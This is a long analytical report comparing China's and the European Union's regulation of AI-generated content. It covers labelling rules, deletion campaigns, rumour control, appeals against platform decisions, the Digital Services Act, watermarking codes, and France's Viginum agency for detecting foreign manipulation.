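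In April 2026 the CAC acted against three ByteDance services for failing to label AI-generated content properly. TechNode calls them CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina, while Reuters' *China’s cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (2026) uses the Chinese names Jianying for the editing app CapCut and Jimeng AI for the generator Dreamina. Officials summoned the companies, ordered them to correct the problem, issued warnings and penalised the staff responsible, but gave no details of those penalties.

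These incentives also affect the threshold that a platform chooses. In China, a missed fake can bring a company a summons from the regulator, whereas a wrong flag may only annoy one user. If the company considers a miss nineteen times as bad as a wrong flag, it will flag everything with more than a 5% chance of being synthetic. Because that threshold is low and detectors are unreliable on reshared content, many of its flags will fall on human work.

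China controls AI-generated content mainly through duties on companies. Its labelling system extends to AI the older Chinese method of making companies delete content. The authorities also do some monitoring themselves. *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* (2026), a report on a Chinese state website, describes a Beijing system that combines platforms' self-checks with regular monitoring, technical screening and case reviews. In 2025 the law professor Wu Shenkuo also mentioned a national monitoring platform, though Yu's later article does not describe one. No publicly known Chinese system resembles Russia's Zefir.

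Making platforms responsible for detection benefits the state because the companies pay for the reviewers and computing, and because there is no official detector whose error rate an outsider could demand to see. Platform filtering can also reach private messages. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, showed in 2019 that WeChat compared images in private chats with a blacklist of file fingerprints and blocked the matches. The labelling rules do not require platforms to scan private messages for synthetic content, but a company that already filters them would not need to build much to do so.

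Some controls apply before there is any file for a platform to label, as when a chatbot refuses to write a satire of a party leader. The 2023 rules on generative AI require its output to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power, and developers must pass a security assessment before they launch a public service.

### From synthetic to fictional to harmful

The technical definition in the Measures lasted about eight months. In May 2026 the regulator ordered every platform to require creators to label short videos before publishing them. Xinhua's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026) reports that creators must disclose fictional elements as well as AI-generated material. MLex's *China orders mandatory AI, content labels for short videos across platforms* (2026) reports that the order sets six compulsory categories and extends a trial with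 12 large companies.

The labelling rules can now also cover whether a scene really happened, which no AI detector can determine. The CAC's first examples of violations, published on 10 July in 中国网's *中央网信办从严处置一批短视频内容标注不规范的账号和平台* (2026), mostly involved staged hardship. One account showed a single father delivering takeaway meals with a child, and another invented a daughter, lost for 28 years, who was pregnant and working as a courier. Others acted out quarrels between wives and mothers-in-law, or the rescue of a bride abandoned on a motorway. The regulator silenced or closed the accounts.

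Viewers who felt sorry for these people, and perhaps sent money, had been deceived, so a label saying "fictional" seems a mild remedy. In two months, platforms also corrected or added about 1.275 million labels and deleted about 241,000 videos, so correction was about five times as common as deletion. But the CAC objected to more than deception, accusing some accounts of exaggerating family conflict and aggravating social anxiety. Many real couriers have hard lives, and one who films a bad shift now has to worry that a moderator won't believe it.

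The yearly Qinglang ("clear and bright") campaigns are wider still. The 2026 campaign on AI began on 30 April. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reports that it covered disinformation, harm to minors and "digital swill", meaning low-grade AI content with muddled logic, harmful values or distorted cultural narratives. The September notice gives the example of accounts that used AI to rewrite the classic novels *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* and *Journey to the West* and overturned the characters' personalities. The broadcasting regulator runs its own campaign against such videos, and 澎湃新闻's *持续整治“AI魔改”，10月清理违规视频1.1万余条* (2026) reports that platforms removed more than 11,000 of them in October. Videos like these, such as one that puts a machine-gun fight in a sixteenth-century novel, do not mislead viewers about facts, so the objection to them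 is one of taste and ideology.

### More than eleven million deletions

The authorities publish their totals often. The periods and targets overlap, so the rows below should not be added up.

| Announced | Target | Items removed | Accounts penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | AI misuse, first phase of the 2025 campaign | 960,000 | 3,700 |
| 12 February 2026 | Unlabelled AI content | 543,000 | 13,421 |
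| 12 May 2026 | Fake or misleading short videos since January | 520,000 | 68,000 |
| 6 July 2026 | AI campaign, first phase: unregistered models, weak filters, faulty labels | Over 6 million | 26,000 |
| 10 July 2026 | Short videos that broke the labelling order | 241,000 | 21,000 |
| 2 September 2026 | AI campaign, second phase: false information, impersonation, vulgarity, harm to minors | 5.61 million | 49,000 |
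| 6 November 2026 | AI impersonation of public figures | 47,000 | 3,961 |

Over its two phases, the campaign removed more than 11.6 million items and penalised about 75,000 accounts in roughly four months. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) wrongly gives 5.61 million removals as the total for the whole campaign. The first phase alone removed more than 6 million items, according to 香港中通社's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026).

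The first phase in 2026 removed about six times as much as the first phase in 2025. The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026) gives the 2025 figures. The increase does not by itself show that enforcement became more severe, because people were making far more AI content by 2026 and regulators had more rules to enforce.

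The totals also lack the details most needed to judge censorship. The February figure comes closest to counting only labelling failures, but TechNode also lists invented stories, malicious fake incidents and impersonation among the violations. The CAC has not published how many of the 5.61 million items were synthetic, false or merely vulgar, or how many users complained successfully. Yicai Global (2026), which reported the May figures, describes the short videos as fake, misleading or "hard-to-verify". The last category is worrying because much true news is hard to verify when it first appears.

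### The cases that the authorities publish

Many of the published cases are fraud or impersonation. The November action concerned fake celebrities used to sell goods or attract followers, according to 每日经济新闻's *网信部门从严查处利用AI技术假冒仿冒公众人物问题 处置账号3961个* (2026). The September notice describes accounts that put public figures' faces into pictures of kissing and suggestive dancing for profit, and AI presenters that misled elderly people with false advertising. The best-known victim is Lei Jun, the head of the electronics company Xiaomi. In 2024, videos that used a clone of his voice to complain about traffic jams and public holidays received more than 120 million views. Some were insulting and others were closer to jokes.

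Companies get a good deal of protection too. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) summarises 14 cases of rumours about businesses that the police publicised in August 2026. Two men used AI to make videos of car crashes that never happened. A third man, in Yangzhou, claimed that a company's genuine video of a drifting car was AI-generated. He also made up an accident involving a self-driving vehicle. Most of the people in the 14 cases received administrative penalties.

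The Yangzhou case is unusual because someone falsely claimed that something real was fake. A rule against such claims could limit the liar's dividend. It would do the most good if police applied it to officials, who have more to gain from discrediting a genuine video than a man with a grudge against a carmaker does.

Another large group of cases involves fake disaster reports. OECD's *China Detains and Penalizes Individuals for AI-Generated Flood Disaster Misinformation* (2026) records four detentions and 23 other penalties in July 2026 for AI-made flood content, which had disrupted emergency work in several provinces. OECD's *Chinese Police Crack Down on AI-Generated Misinformation Online* (2026) records penalties in Gansu and Henan for fake war reports and disaster news. Both entries are short, machine-written summaries of press reports, so they support little beyond the outline of the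 cases. Most countries would probably want to stop fake flood reports, which can send rescuers to the wrong place.

The cases about the economy and the government are harder to judge. Sixth Tone's *Death, Bans, and Fines* describes a CAC list of well-known AI-generated fake news. One story put the death rate of people born in the 1980s at 5.2%, another claimed that Guangzhou had banned food delivery, and a third claimed that officials in Shandong had fined a fruit vendor 1.4 million yuan for trading without a licence. The state holds the mortality records, the city's regulations and the vendor's file, so the public has to take the denials largely on trust, though all three stories may well be false. Caixin's *China Targets AI-Generated Misinformation, Illegal Stock Tips in New Cleanup* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the CAC and the securities regulator punished accounts that had invented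 policies and promoted shares illegally. Some of those accounts were probably cheating investors.

Two actions from mid-2026 come closest to openly targeting criticism of the state. OECD's *China Cracks Down on AI-Generated Military Misinformation* (2026) describes the closure of accounts whose AI-made stories were "false or defamatory" and undermined military morale, which true stories can also do. In May, according to MLex's *China cites AI labeling violations in crackdown on 'self-media' accounts* (2026), the regulator punished independent accounts both for unlabelled AI content and for failing to cite sources on current affairs, public policy and social events. OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* gives the number removed. Someone with an anonymous source inside a ministry cannot cite it, so the sourcing rule affects the kind of reporting that officials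 like least.

None of these cases clearly involves a true statement that the authorities suppressed. That is weak evidence of restraint, because the authorities chose which cases to publish and named only a tiny fraction of the eleven million.

### Who decides that something is a rumour

China has an official website for denials, the China Internet Joint Rumour-Refuting Platform, usually called Piyao ("refuting rumours"), which opened in August 2018. The CAC's centre for reporting illegal and harmful information runs it with the state news agency Xinhua, and it carries statements from ministries, local governments and state media. Much of the work is useful. In June 2025 the reporting centre and the China Association for Science and Technology presented model cases that included false earthquake claims and invented data disguised as professional reports, according to MLex's *China unveils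 typical cases of cross-agency efforts to combat AI-generated rumors* (2025).

Piyao announces conclusions that the relevant authority has already reached and is not itself a detector, so a ministry accused of something can supply the text that declares the accusation a rumour. Police may detain a person for up to ten days, without going to court, for spreading rumours that disturb public order. In March 2025 a man named Xu used an AI writing tool to produce a story about a celebrity who had gambled away a fortune, and police detained him for eight days. Courts can impose up to seven years in prison for inventing reports of disasters or epidemics if the reports have serious consequences.

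The best-known mistake did not involve AI. On 3 January 2020, police in Wuhan made the eye doctor Li Wenliang sign a reprimand for false statements because he had warned colleagues in a chat group about patients with a SARS-like illness, which was Covid-19. Later that month the Supreme People's Court published an article suggesting that the public might have been better off believing such "rumours". The police withdrew the reprimand in March, after Li had died of the disease. Quick official verdicts are badly suited to cases like this, where a warning names the wrong virus but is right about the danger.

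Critics abroad focus on punishments like these rather than on labels. Zhang Zhan, a former lawyer who filmed in Wuhan's hospitals and streets in early 2020, was sentenced that December to four years in prison for "picking quarrels and provoking trouble". The UN human rights office called the case an example of an excessive clampdown on free expression. Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries on political freedoms, ranked China joint last in the world for internet freedom in 2024. Zhang's videos were genuine, and the authorities did not need a detector to punish her. If a platform wrongly labelled such a video "suspected AI" now, viewers would have another reason to doubt it.

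### Appealing against a label

A user can appeal to the platform and then sue it, and a recent case shows that this can work. A user, Tang, posted a short answer on a content platform. The platform decided it contained unlabelled AI content, hid it and silenced the account for a day. Tang appealed without success and then sued in the Beijing Internet Court, a specialised court for online disputes. 上游新闻's *原创内容被判“AI生成未标识” 用户把平台告了* (2026) carries the state broadcaster's account of the judgment.

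The platform argued that software and a human reviewer had both identified the text as AI-generated, and that it did not have to explain how because the method was a technical secret. The court rejected this argument because the platform controlled the software and the result, while Tang could not reasonably prove authorship, since nobody keeps drafts of a short answer written on the spot. The platform therefore had to provide evidence or an explanation. It offered neither, so the court found that it had broken its contract and ordered it to restore the answer and delete the violation from its records. One of the judges added that platforms should explain their algorithms, and the remedies for mistakes, in terms users can understand.

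This rule is better than what many wrongly accused writers have elsewhere, and it gives platforms more reason to avoid wrong flags. *平台删除未标识AI生成文章称“技术秘密无需向作者解释” 法院判决：需解释、恢复文章* (费, 2026) reports that the same court counted 311 lawsuits over platforms' penalties in 2024, 2,970 in 2025 and 6,909 in the first ten months of 2026. These include disputes about online shops and livestreamed sales, so only some of them concern speech.

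But Tang's claim was a contract dispute with a company, and the court did not examine any act of the state. It also upheld the platform's right to review content for AI. If a platform removes a post because the CAC ordered it to, the company can point to the order, and the user would have to challenge a government agency in courts that answer to the Communist Party. A lawsuit also takes far longer than a one-day silence. In another case, the same court upheld a permanent ban on the account of a user named Zhang, who had lent it out and whose account somebody else then used to post sexual advertising. The judges reasoned that the person whose verified name is on an account is responsible for its security.

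### Who is exempt

The Measures contain no exemption for state media or officials, and their ban on removing or forging labels applies to "any organization or individual". However, according to the CAC's question-and-answer text, any separate state provisions for activities such as news publishing, film production or the arts take precedence over the labelling rules, so these activities could later be treated differently.

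The deep-synthesis rules give approved outlets a clearer privilege. People may repost news made with deep-synthesis tools only if it comes from an outlet on the CAC's list of approved sources. Caixin, one of China's most respected business publications, lost its place on the list in 2021. Others may therefore repost an AI-made news report from state media, but nobody may lawfully repost one from an independent account, even if it is accurate and correctly labelled.

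The labelling rules apply only within China. In 2023 the American research company Graphika found accounts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube promoting the Chinese government's views through a fictitious news channel with AI-generated presenters. Graphika called the operation state-aligned but did not establish who ran it. China blocks all three platforms, so the regulator's campaigns against unlabelled synthetic news do not cover them.

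## European Union: labelling duties without a central detector

The European Union, like China, requires AI companies to mark what their tools produce, and Chinese officials cite the EU's law in defence of their own. Unlike Russia, the EU does not search centrally for fakes. Its AI Act sets the rules for marking and labelling AI-generated content, while a separate law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), governs how platforms handle illegal or risky posts. American officials and Poland's president have called the DSA an instrument of censorship.

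### Makers mark, publishers label

Article 50 of the AI Act sets different duties for those who make generators and those who publish the results. A company that offers a generator under its own name, a "provider", must put a machine-readable mark in the images, video, sound and text it produces and make them detectable as AI-made. Anyone who uses a generator professionally, a "deployer", must tell the audience that a deepfake they publish is AI-made. People must be able to see or hear this notice without a special tool, so the machine-readable mark is not enough. Deployers must also label AI-written text that informs the public about matters such as politics or health.

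The labelling duties have important exceptions. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the EU's executive interprets both, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle their meaning. Providers need not mark routine edits such as spelling corrections, noise reduction or translations that keep the meaning. This reduces the risk that a rule on AI content would cover most political speech simply because people use AI to polish or translate it.

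Artists and satirists still have to disclose a deepfake, but they can do so where it does not spoil the work, for example in a film's credits. A manipulated picture that mocks a politician's policy qualifies for this lighter rule. Deadpan satire might not qualify, because the work must be evidently satirical to its viewers.

Newspapers can publish AI-written text without a label if a person has checked its substance, including the facts, and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A spell-check is not enough. The exception covers only text, so a newspaper that makes a deepfake must label it. Police and other authorities need not label a deepfake if a law authorises its use to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime.

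Private individuals have the widest exemption. Someone who makes a deepfake in a purely personal capacity does not have to label it, even when posting it on social media. The water-company employee in the hypothetical reservoir case would therefore break no EU labelling rule, whereas China requires people who post short videos to declare AI content. The exemption protects a great deal of ordinary speech, but it also covers many amateur forgers. Anyone who regularly earns money from such posts counts as a professional.

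The AI Act's definition of a deepfake is also broader than the usual one. It covers AI-made images, audio and video that resemble existing people, places, objects or events and that somebody could wrongly take to be "authentic or truthful". The Commission includes things that could plausibly exist, so an invented flood in a realistic town could qualify, while a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. The publisher's intention is irrelevant. The Commission takes "truthful" to include factual correctness, which is awkward in a labelling law, but this affects only whether content that AI has made or altered needs a label. China's order on short videos also covers staged scenes that people filmed without AI.

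All of these duties now apply. They began on 2 August 2026, except that generators already on the market by that date had until 2 December to start marking their output, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The law that made this exception also delays rules for high-risk AI systems until late 2027 or 2028, but those delays do not affect labels, as explained in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

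Since 2 December, the amending law has also banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, compared with €15 million or 3% for failing to mark output. The ban applies to tools that harm identifiable victims and does not require anyone to judge political claims.

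### A free detector from every signatory

The AI Act requires AI output to be detectable but does not specify a method. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which the European Commission published in June, sets one out. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to convince regulators that its own method is good enough. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the Code adequate.

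About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026). Signatories of the section for providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The published list does not include xAI, Midjourney or ByteDance, which still have to obey Article 50 for any generator they offer in the EU.

Signatories normally have to apply two marks, signed metadata and a hidden watermark. Forging the metadata would therefore take a trusted signing key, whereas China's standard does not require one. Text pasted into a web page cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and text under 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) needs neither mark. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Anthropic explained in August how it would mark text from its model Claude, and that experts rejected claims that watermarks make AI writing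 worse.

The European mark also reveals less about users. The metadata must state that AI made or altered the content, and the Code encourages companies to add the tool's name and the time but leave out private information. Unlike China's implicit label, the mark does not have to include a number for each item. A European investigator might still trace a file through an AI company's logs, but the Code makes logging optional and gives users control over what the company records.

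Each signatory must offer a free detector for its own marks, and the general public must have access to it wherever the public may see the content. Companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very many requests. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups get free, unlimited access. Because text watermarks are less reliable, a company may restrict their detection to verified experts for now.

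A company that runs one of these detectors may use a submitted file for almost nothing except the check, and must delete it as soon as the check is complete. The result must show whether it is based on metadata, a watermark or some other method. Users can download a signed copy of the result with a timestamp, which could help someone in a dispute with a platform or an official.

Software that looks for traces of AI in unmarked files is optional under the Code. Bontcheva and colleagues judged such detectors too immature to meet the Act's quality requirements, which is consistent with the detectors' poor results on reshared and compressed media. The EU therefore relies on marks and accepts that it will miss forgers who avoid them.

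Signatories must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, because someone who finds a suspicious clip will rarely know which company's detector to use. They can adopt a standard way to send a query to the right company, add a readable marker to each file that shows which detector to use, or build a shared detector. A shared detector would be the closest thing in the EU to a central one, but the companies would run it, and officials would be among its users.

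### Detectors for newsrooms

The EU funds detectors that examine unmarked files. The research project vera.ai, which began in 2022, brought together universities, research institutes, the news agency AFP and the broadcaster Deutsche Welle to build tools for checking images, video and sound. Earlier EU projects produced the InVID-WeVerify browser plug-in, which breaks a video into still frames, searches the web for older copies and reads the metadata. The plug-in offers its more advanced tools, including detectors of synthetic media, mainly to registered journalists, fact-checkers and researchers.

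The EU has some influence over these tools through its funding, but it does not run them. Journalists decide which clips to check and report the results in articles, which readers and rival newsrooms can dispute. National agencies that watch for foreign manipulation, such as France's Viginum, work separately from this system.

### How a platform handles a deepfake

The AI Act does not oblige platforms to look for deepfakes that other people post, and a platform that only carries a post is not a deployer under the Act. The European Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks that identify AI content and help users recognise it. The Digital Services Act governs removal, and has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to the rest since February 2024.

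The DSA requires platforms to deal with illegal content when somebody reports it, but leaves other EU laws and national laws to define what is illegal. It does not itself ban deepfakes or false statements. A deepfake used for fraud is almost always illegal, and one that shows a minister taking a bribe may be defamatory. A false rumour about a reservoir often breaks no law. The DSA also treats a post as illegal if it breaks a bad national law, provided that law is compatible with EU law. In 2020, for example, Hungary made it a crime, with up to five years in prison, to spread falsehoods that obstruct the response to an emergency.

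The DSA also forbids governments from requiring platforms to monitor everything their users post. Platforms may still scan posts voluntarily, and all the large ones do.

Ordinary users can report a post, and so can "trusted flaggers", public or private organisations with relevant expertise that a national regulator appoints. Platforms must deal with a trusted flagger's reports first, but they make their own decision on each one. In October 2024 Germany's regulator announced the country's first trusted flagger and said that "fake news" could now be removed quickly. After public criticism, it amended the announcement to refer to illegal content. The flagger's legal powers had not changed, but the regulator itself had blurred the difference between false and unlawful content.

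Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess "systemic risks" every year and take steps to reduce them. These risks include negative effects on elections, civic debate and freedom of expression. The DSA lists prominent marks on realistic fakes as one such step, whether the fakes were made with AI or with older editing software. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaching these duties.

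### Reasons, appeals and reversals

A platform that removes a post, makes it less visible or suspends an account must normally tell the user why. It must name the law or platform rule the user broke and disclose whether software was involved in the decision, but it does not have to give a detector's score or threshold.

The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform, which may not rely on software alone to decide the complaint. After that, the user can go to court or to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. Dispute bodies charge users little or nothing, but their decisions do not bind the platform, and a case can take 90 days or more, which is too long for a post about an imminent election.

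These rights do not clearly cover labels. The DSA's list of decisions that trigger an explanation and an appeal mentions removal, reduced visibility and suspended accounts or payments. If a platform wrongly labels a genuine video "AI-generated" and leaves it online, the person who posted it may have no right to challenge the label unless the label also reduces the video's audience. This gap will matter more as more platforms attach labels automatically.

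People who appeal often win. By the Commission's count, users challenged about 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in the DSA's first two years, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. In the first half of 2025, dispute bodies overturned 52% of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, ruled against the platform in more than three quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions, partly because platforms had often failed to send it the disputed post.

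People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so none of these figures measures the platforms' overall error rate. Many of the decisions concern spam, adverts or suspended accounts, not political speech. But tens of millions of reversals show that platforms make many mistakes and that appeals can correct them. Neither Russia nor China publishes comparable figures for its monitoring system.

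### The charge of censorship by pressure

American critics argue that the EU does not need to order removals because it can frighten platforms into making them. In July 2025 the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee called the DSA a foreign censorship threat in a staff report, and it published a second report in February 2026. The critics say that one of the risks platforms must address, "negative effects on civic discourse", could describe a great deal of lawful speech, so a platform that fears a 6% fine will remove more than the law requires. They add that Americans lose speech too, because it is easier for platforms to write one rulebook for the whole world.

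The critics have some good evidence. When X left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation in May 2023, Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the DSA, wrote that the company could run but could not hide. In August 2024 he sent X's owner, Elon Musk, a public letter about the platform's legal duties, hours before Musk interviewed the presidential candidate Donald Trump. Such a letter can intimidate without mentioning a particular post when its author can open an investigation. The Commission said it had not approved the letter's timing or wording. The interview went ahead, and Breton resigned the following month.

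The committee also obtained company documents by subpoena. Its second report cites TikTok papers that link changes in the platform's worldwide rules, including those on misinformation, to compliance with the DSA. If the committee read them correctly, the law did affect lawful speech outside Europe. However, the committee's staff chose which documents to publish, and its summaries can mislead. For example, the first report objected that a 2025 Commission training exercise had treated the phrase "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech. In the exercise, the phrase was a comment below a picture that called a Muslim woman a terrorist.

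The dispute escalated in December 2025, when the US State Department barred Breton and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation from entering the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to suppress speech. The US government had objected to indirect pressure on speech, but it was now punishing people largely for what they had advocated.

Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, made a different objection in January 2026, when he vetoed a bill to put the DSA into effect there. The bill would have let officials order platforms to block content connected with a list of crimes, and the person who posted it could have gone to court only afterwards. Nawrocki compared this to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The comparison exaggerates, because the list covered specific offences and not falsehood in general, but letting an official decide before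 a judge was a real weakness. The power to block came largely from the Polish bill, because the DSA lets each country decide which authorities may issue such orders. The DSA still applies directly to platforms in Poland, as in every member state, but the veto left the country without a regulator fully equipped to enforce users' rights to reasons and appeals.

### What the Commission has enforced

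The Commission replies that the DSA does not define illegal content. It also said in 2025 that more than 99% of moderation decisions were based on platforms' own terms and conditions, and less than 0.001% on orders from authorities. These figures are inconsistent with the Chinese model, in which regulators direct deletion campaigns. But they do not refute the American charge, because a platform that rewrote its terms to avoid a fine would still record removals as breaches of those terms.

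In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X, over blue check marks that anyone could buy, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles for researchers who wanted data. None of these concerned a failure to delete speech. X later proposed changes, and MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission approved them in July 2026. In January 2026 the Commission also opened an investigation into sexualised deepfakes that users had made with Grok, the chatbot built into X.

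Other cases concern fraud and children. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* announces a provisional finding that Meta failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. Sarah K's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026) focuses on children's safety and addictive design. This review comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which favours strong enforcement and whose head, Imran Ahmed, was one of the five people the United States barred.

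In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that people appealing Meta's removal of their posts could not properly explain their side or supply evidence. Meta has since promised to make it easier both to report illegal content and to challenge moderation decisions, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

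None of these actions punished a platform for leaving a particular lawful post online. But the Commission's investigation of X, which began in December 2023, also covered illegal content and manipulated information, and the Commission did not decide those parts when it fined the company. Private meetings and unfinished investigations can influence a company without producing a decision that a court could review. The Commission is also a political body whose members are nominated by national governments, so a charge of political pressure is easier to sustain against it than it would be against an independent regulator.

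### Whether platforms remove too much lawful speech

Platforms remove lawful speech in Europe. The Future of Free Speech, a research centre at Vanderbilt University, examined comments that had disappeared from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden. In a 2024 report, it judged that between 87.5% and 99.7% of them were legal, depending on the country and platform. The researchers could not always tell whether the platform, the page's owner or the commenter had deleted a comment. They collected the data in 2023, around the time the DSA began to apply to the largest platforms, so the findings are weak evidence of the DSA's effect. Platforms also have commercial reasons to delete lawful abuse and spam.

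A better test would compare the same platform's removals of lawful posts inside and outside the EU, before and after the law took effect. Researchers need the platforms' data for this, and the DSA gives them a right to request it. X's refusal to give researchers access to its data was one of the reasons for its fine.

In theory, the DSA gives platforms less incentive to remove too much than China's rules do, because a European platform that deletes too much must explain itself, pay people to review complaints and usually cover the costs of a dispute body. But these costs are small compared with a fine of 6% of turnover, so platforms probably still have more reason to remove doubtful content than to keep it. On current evidence, the DSA seems to have made platforms somewhat more cautious about lawful speech while giving users much better ways to get it restored.

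### Exemptions for the state

Public authorities that use AI must follow the same labelling rules as companies. The European Court of Auditors and the National Bank of Romania have signed the Code's section for deployers. EU institutions face fines of up to €750,000 for breaking the rules. Anyone can complain to the national authorities that enforce the rules. Like a newspaper, a ministry can publish AI-written text without a label if an official has reviewed it and takes responsibility for it, but it must label any deepfake it makes.

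The exception for law enforcement deserves the most attention. The Commission's guidelines give the example of an AI-generated video of events that never happened, which police could publish without a label if a law explicitly authorised this for fighting crime. Such a video might help to catch a fraudster. But each country largely decides for itself what counts as a crime, and in a country that punishes false news, the police could claim the right to use unlabelled fakes against people accused of spreading it.

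## European agencies that watch for foreign manipulation

The EU has no central detector, but several European governments have agencies whose staff monitor online content. Most of these agencies look for foreign information manipulation, meaning covert or deceptive campaigns by foreign actors to influence a public. An agency that pursues only foreigners should in principle have little power over domestic critics, but it still has to read a lot of domestic speech, because foreign campaigns usually work through people who are, or pretend to be, locals.

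### What Viginum looks for

France created Viginum in July 2021 to detect foreign digital interference. It is part of the general secretariat for defence and national security, which answers to the prime minister, and it had 56 staff at the end of 2024. Its activity report for that year (Viginum, 2025) sets out four legal criteria for such interference. A foreign state or other foreign actor must be involved, directly or indirectly. The content must be manifestly inaccurate or misleading. Someone must be spreading it, or planning to, on a massive scale by artificial or automated means. Finally, it must threaten the fundamental interests of the nation.

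Nicolas Roche, who runs the general secretariat, told members of parliament in March 2026 that Viginum is not a "ministry of truth". According to the hearing's transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 40* (2026), he considers the criterion about content less important than the ones about artificial spread and serious harm. Viginum's analysts mostly study accounts, web domains and posting patterns. In late 2023, they found 193 websites that posed as news portals and copied material from Russian news agencies and pro-Russian accounts. Shared technical features led the analysts to TigerWeb, a web developer in occupied Crimea. They did not have to decide whether each article was true, and outsiders could look up the same domains when Viginum published its findings in February 2024.

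Roche also said that deepfakes are not very difficult to detect. That is optimistic, because detectors did badly on reshared videos in field tests. But Viginum depends less on detectors than Russia's Zefir does. It can check which account posted a clip first and what else that account has posted.

The criterion about content may still matter more than Roche suggests. Marc-Antoine Brillant, then head of Viginum, said in April that about 80% of operations exploit true material and 20% invent something, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 58* (2026). If a foreign network amplifies a true story about police violence, the operation meets the legal definition only if Viginum finds the story misleading, which requires a judgement about its meaning. A public finding could also discredit the story and the French people who shared it in good faith.

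### What Viginum may collect and who checks it

Under rules from December 2021, Viginum could collect public posts only from platforms with more than five million monthly visitors in France. The published list had sixteen platforms, including Facebook, TikTok, Telegram and the gaming forum Jeuxvideo.com. Analysts could use platforms that require an account, but not closed groups or private messages. They could not use facial recognition or voice identification, whereas Zefir picks out the people who appear or speak in a video. They also had to delete the data within four months.

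A decree of February 2026 loosened two of these limits. It removed the five-million threshold, because some operations begin on small platforms, and it let Viginum keep data longer. Roche says Viginum still uses only open sources and that the data-protection authority, the CNIL, approved the changes. The changes probably help analysts find campaigns earlier, but they also let the state collect data from small political forums.

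Viginum's focus on foreigners restricts what it can call interference more than what its staff see. In 2024 it detected 259 inauthentic phenomena and linked 174 of them to foreign interference. The other 85 may have included French bot networks, commercial spam or untraced foreign campaigns, and staff had to examine them to find out. HCSP (2026), a report from the French government's planning body, describes all 259 as manipulative, which makes it easy to overlook the third that Viginum did not link to a foreign actor.

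An ethics and scientific committee of eight people oversees Viginum's work. At the end of 2024 its chair was a member of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and its members included a *Le Monde* reporter, a journalist from the news agency AFP and a computer scientist. The committee receives all of Viginum's analyses and publishes an annual report. The new decree also gave it a larger role in supervising data collection. However, the committee is attached to the general secretariat that runs Viginum, and it makes recommendations but has no power to stop a search.

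### The municipal elections of March 2026

Before France's municipal elections in March 2026, the government set up a network to protect the vote. Roche chaired it, and its members included Viginum, the interior ministry, the media regulator and the campaign-finance commission. The network published a bulletin every Friday on what it had or had not found, and it warned candidates before it published anything about them. Viginum detected four or five large operations, none of which reached many people.

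Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation, attacked the Paris candidate Pierre-Yves Bournazel. Other operations targeted candidates from La France insoumise (LFI), a left-wing opposition party. At the April hearing, the LFI deputy Arnaud Le Gall asked why Viginum had identified the Russian operation but not who was behind the attacks on LFI, even though the newspaper *Le Canard enchaîné* had pointed to Israeli companies. Roche replied that his staff already knew Storm-1516's infrastructure well. Brillant said that analysts can link an operation to a known network within six hours, but that a new network sometimes takes two and a half months.

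In May, Viginum's deputy head, Anne-Sophie Dhiver, told members of parliament that analysts had traced an operation against LFI to a private company based in Israel. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 69* (2026) records that they could not identify the company's client. This is good evidence that Viginum will expose attacks on the government's opponents. But voters heard the explanation about two months after the election, and an unknown attacker could benefit from the same delay in the 2027 presidential election.

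Viginum cannot remove anything. It reports fake accounts to platforms and suspicious websites to AFNIC, the registry for French web addresses. The platforms and AFNIC check the reports against their own rules before they close anything. Roche thought platforms had cooperated better during the campaign, probably in part because they knew about the weekly bulletin. This is a form of state pressure, though a mild and unusually public one. Users who lose an account can appeal under the Digital Services Act.

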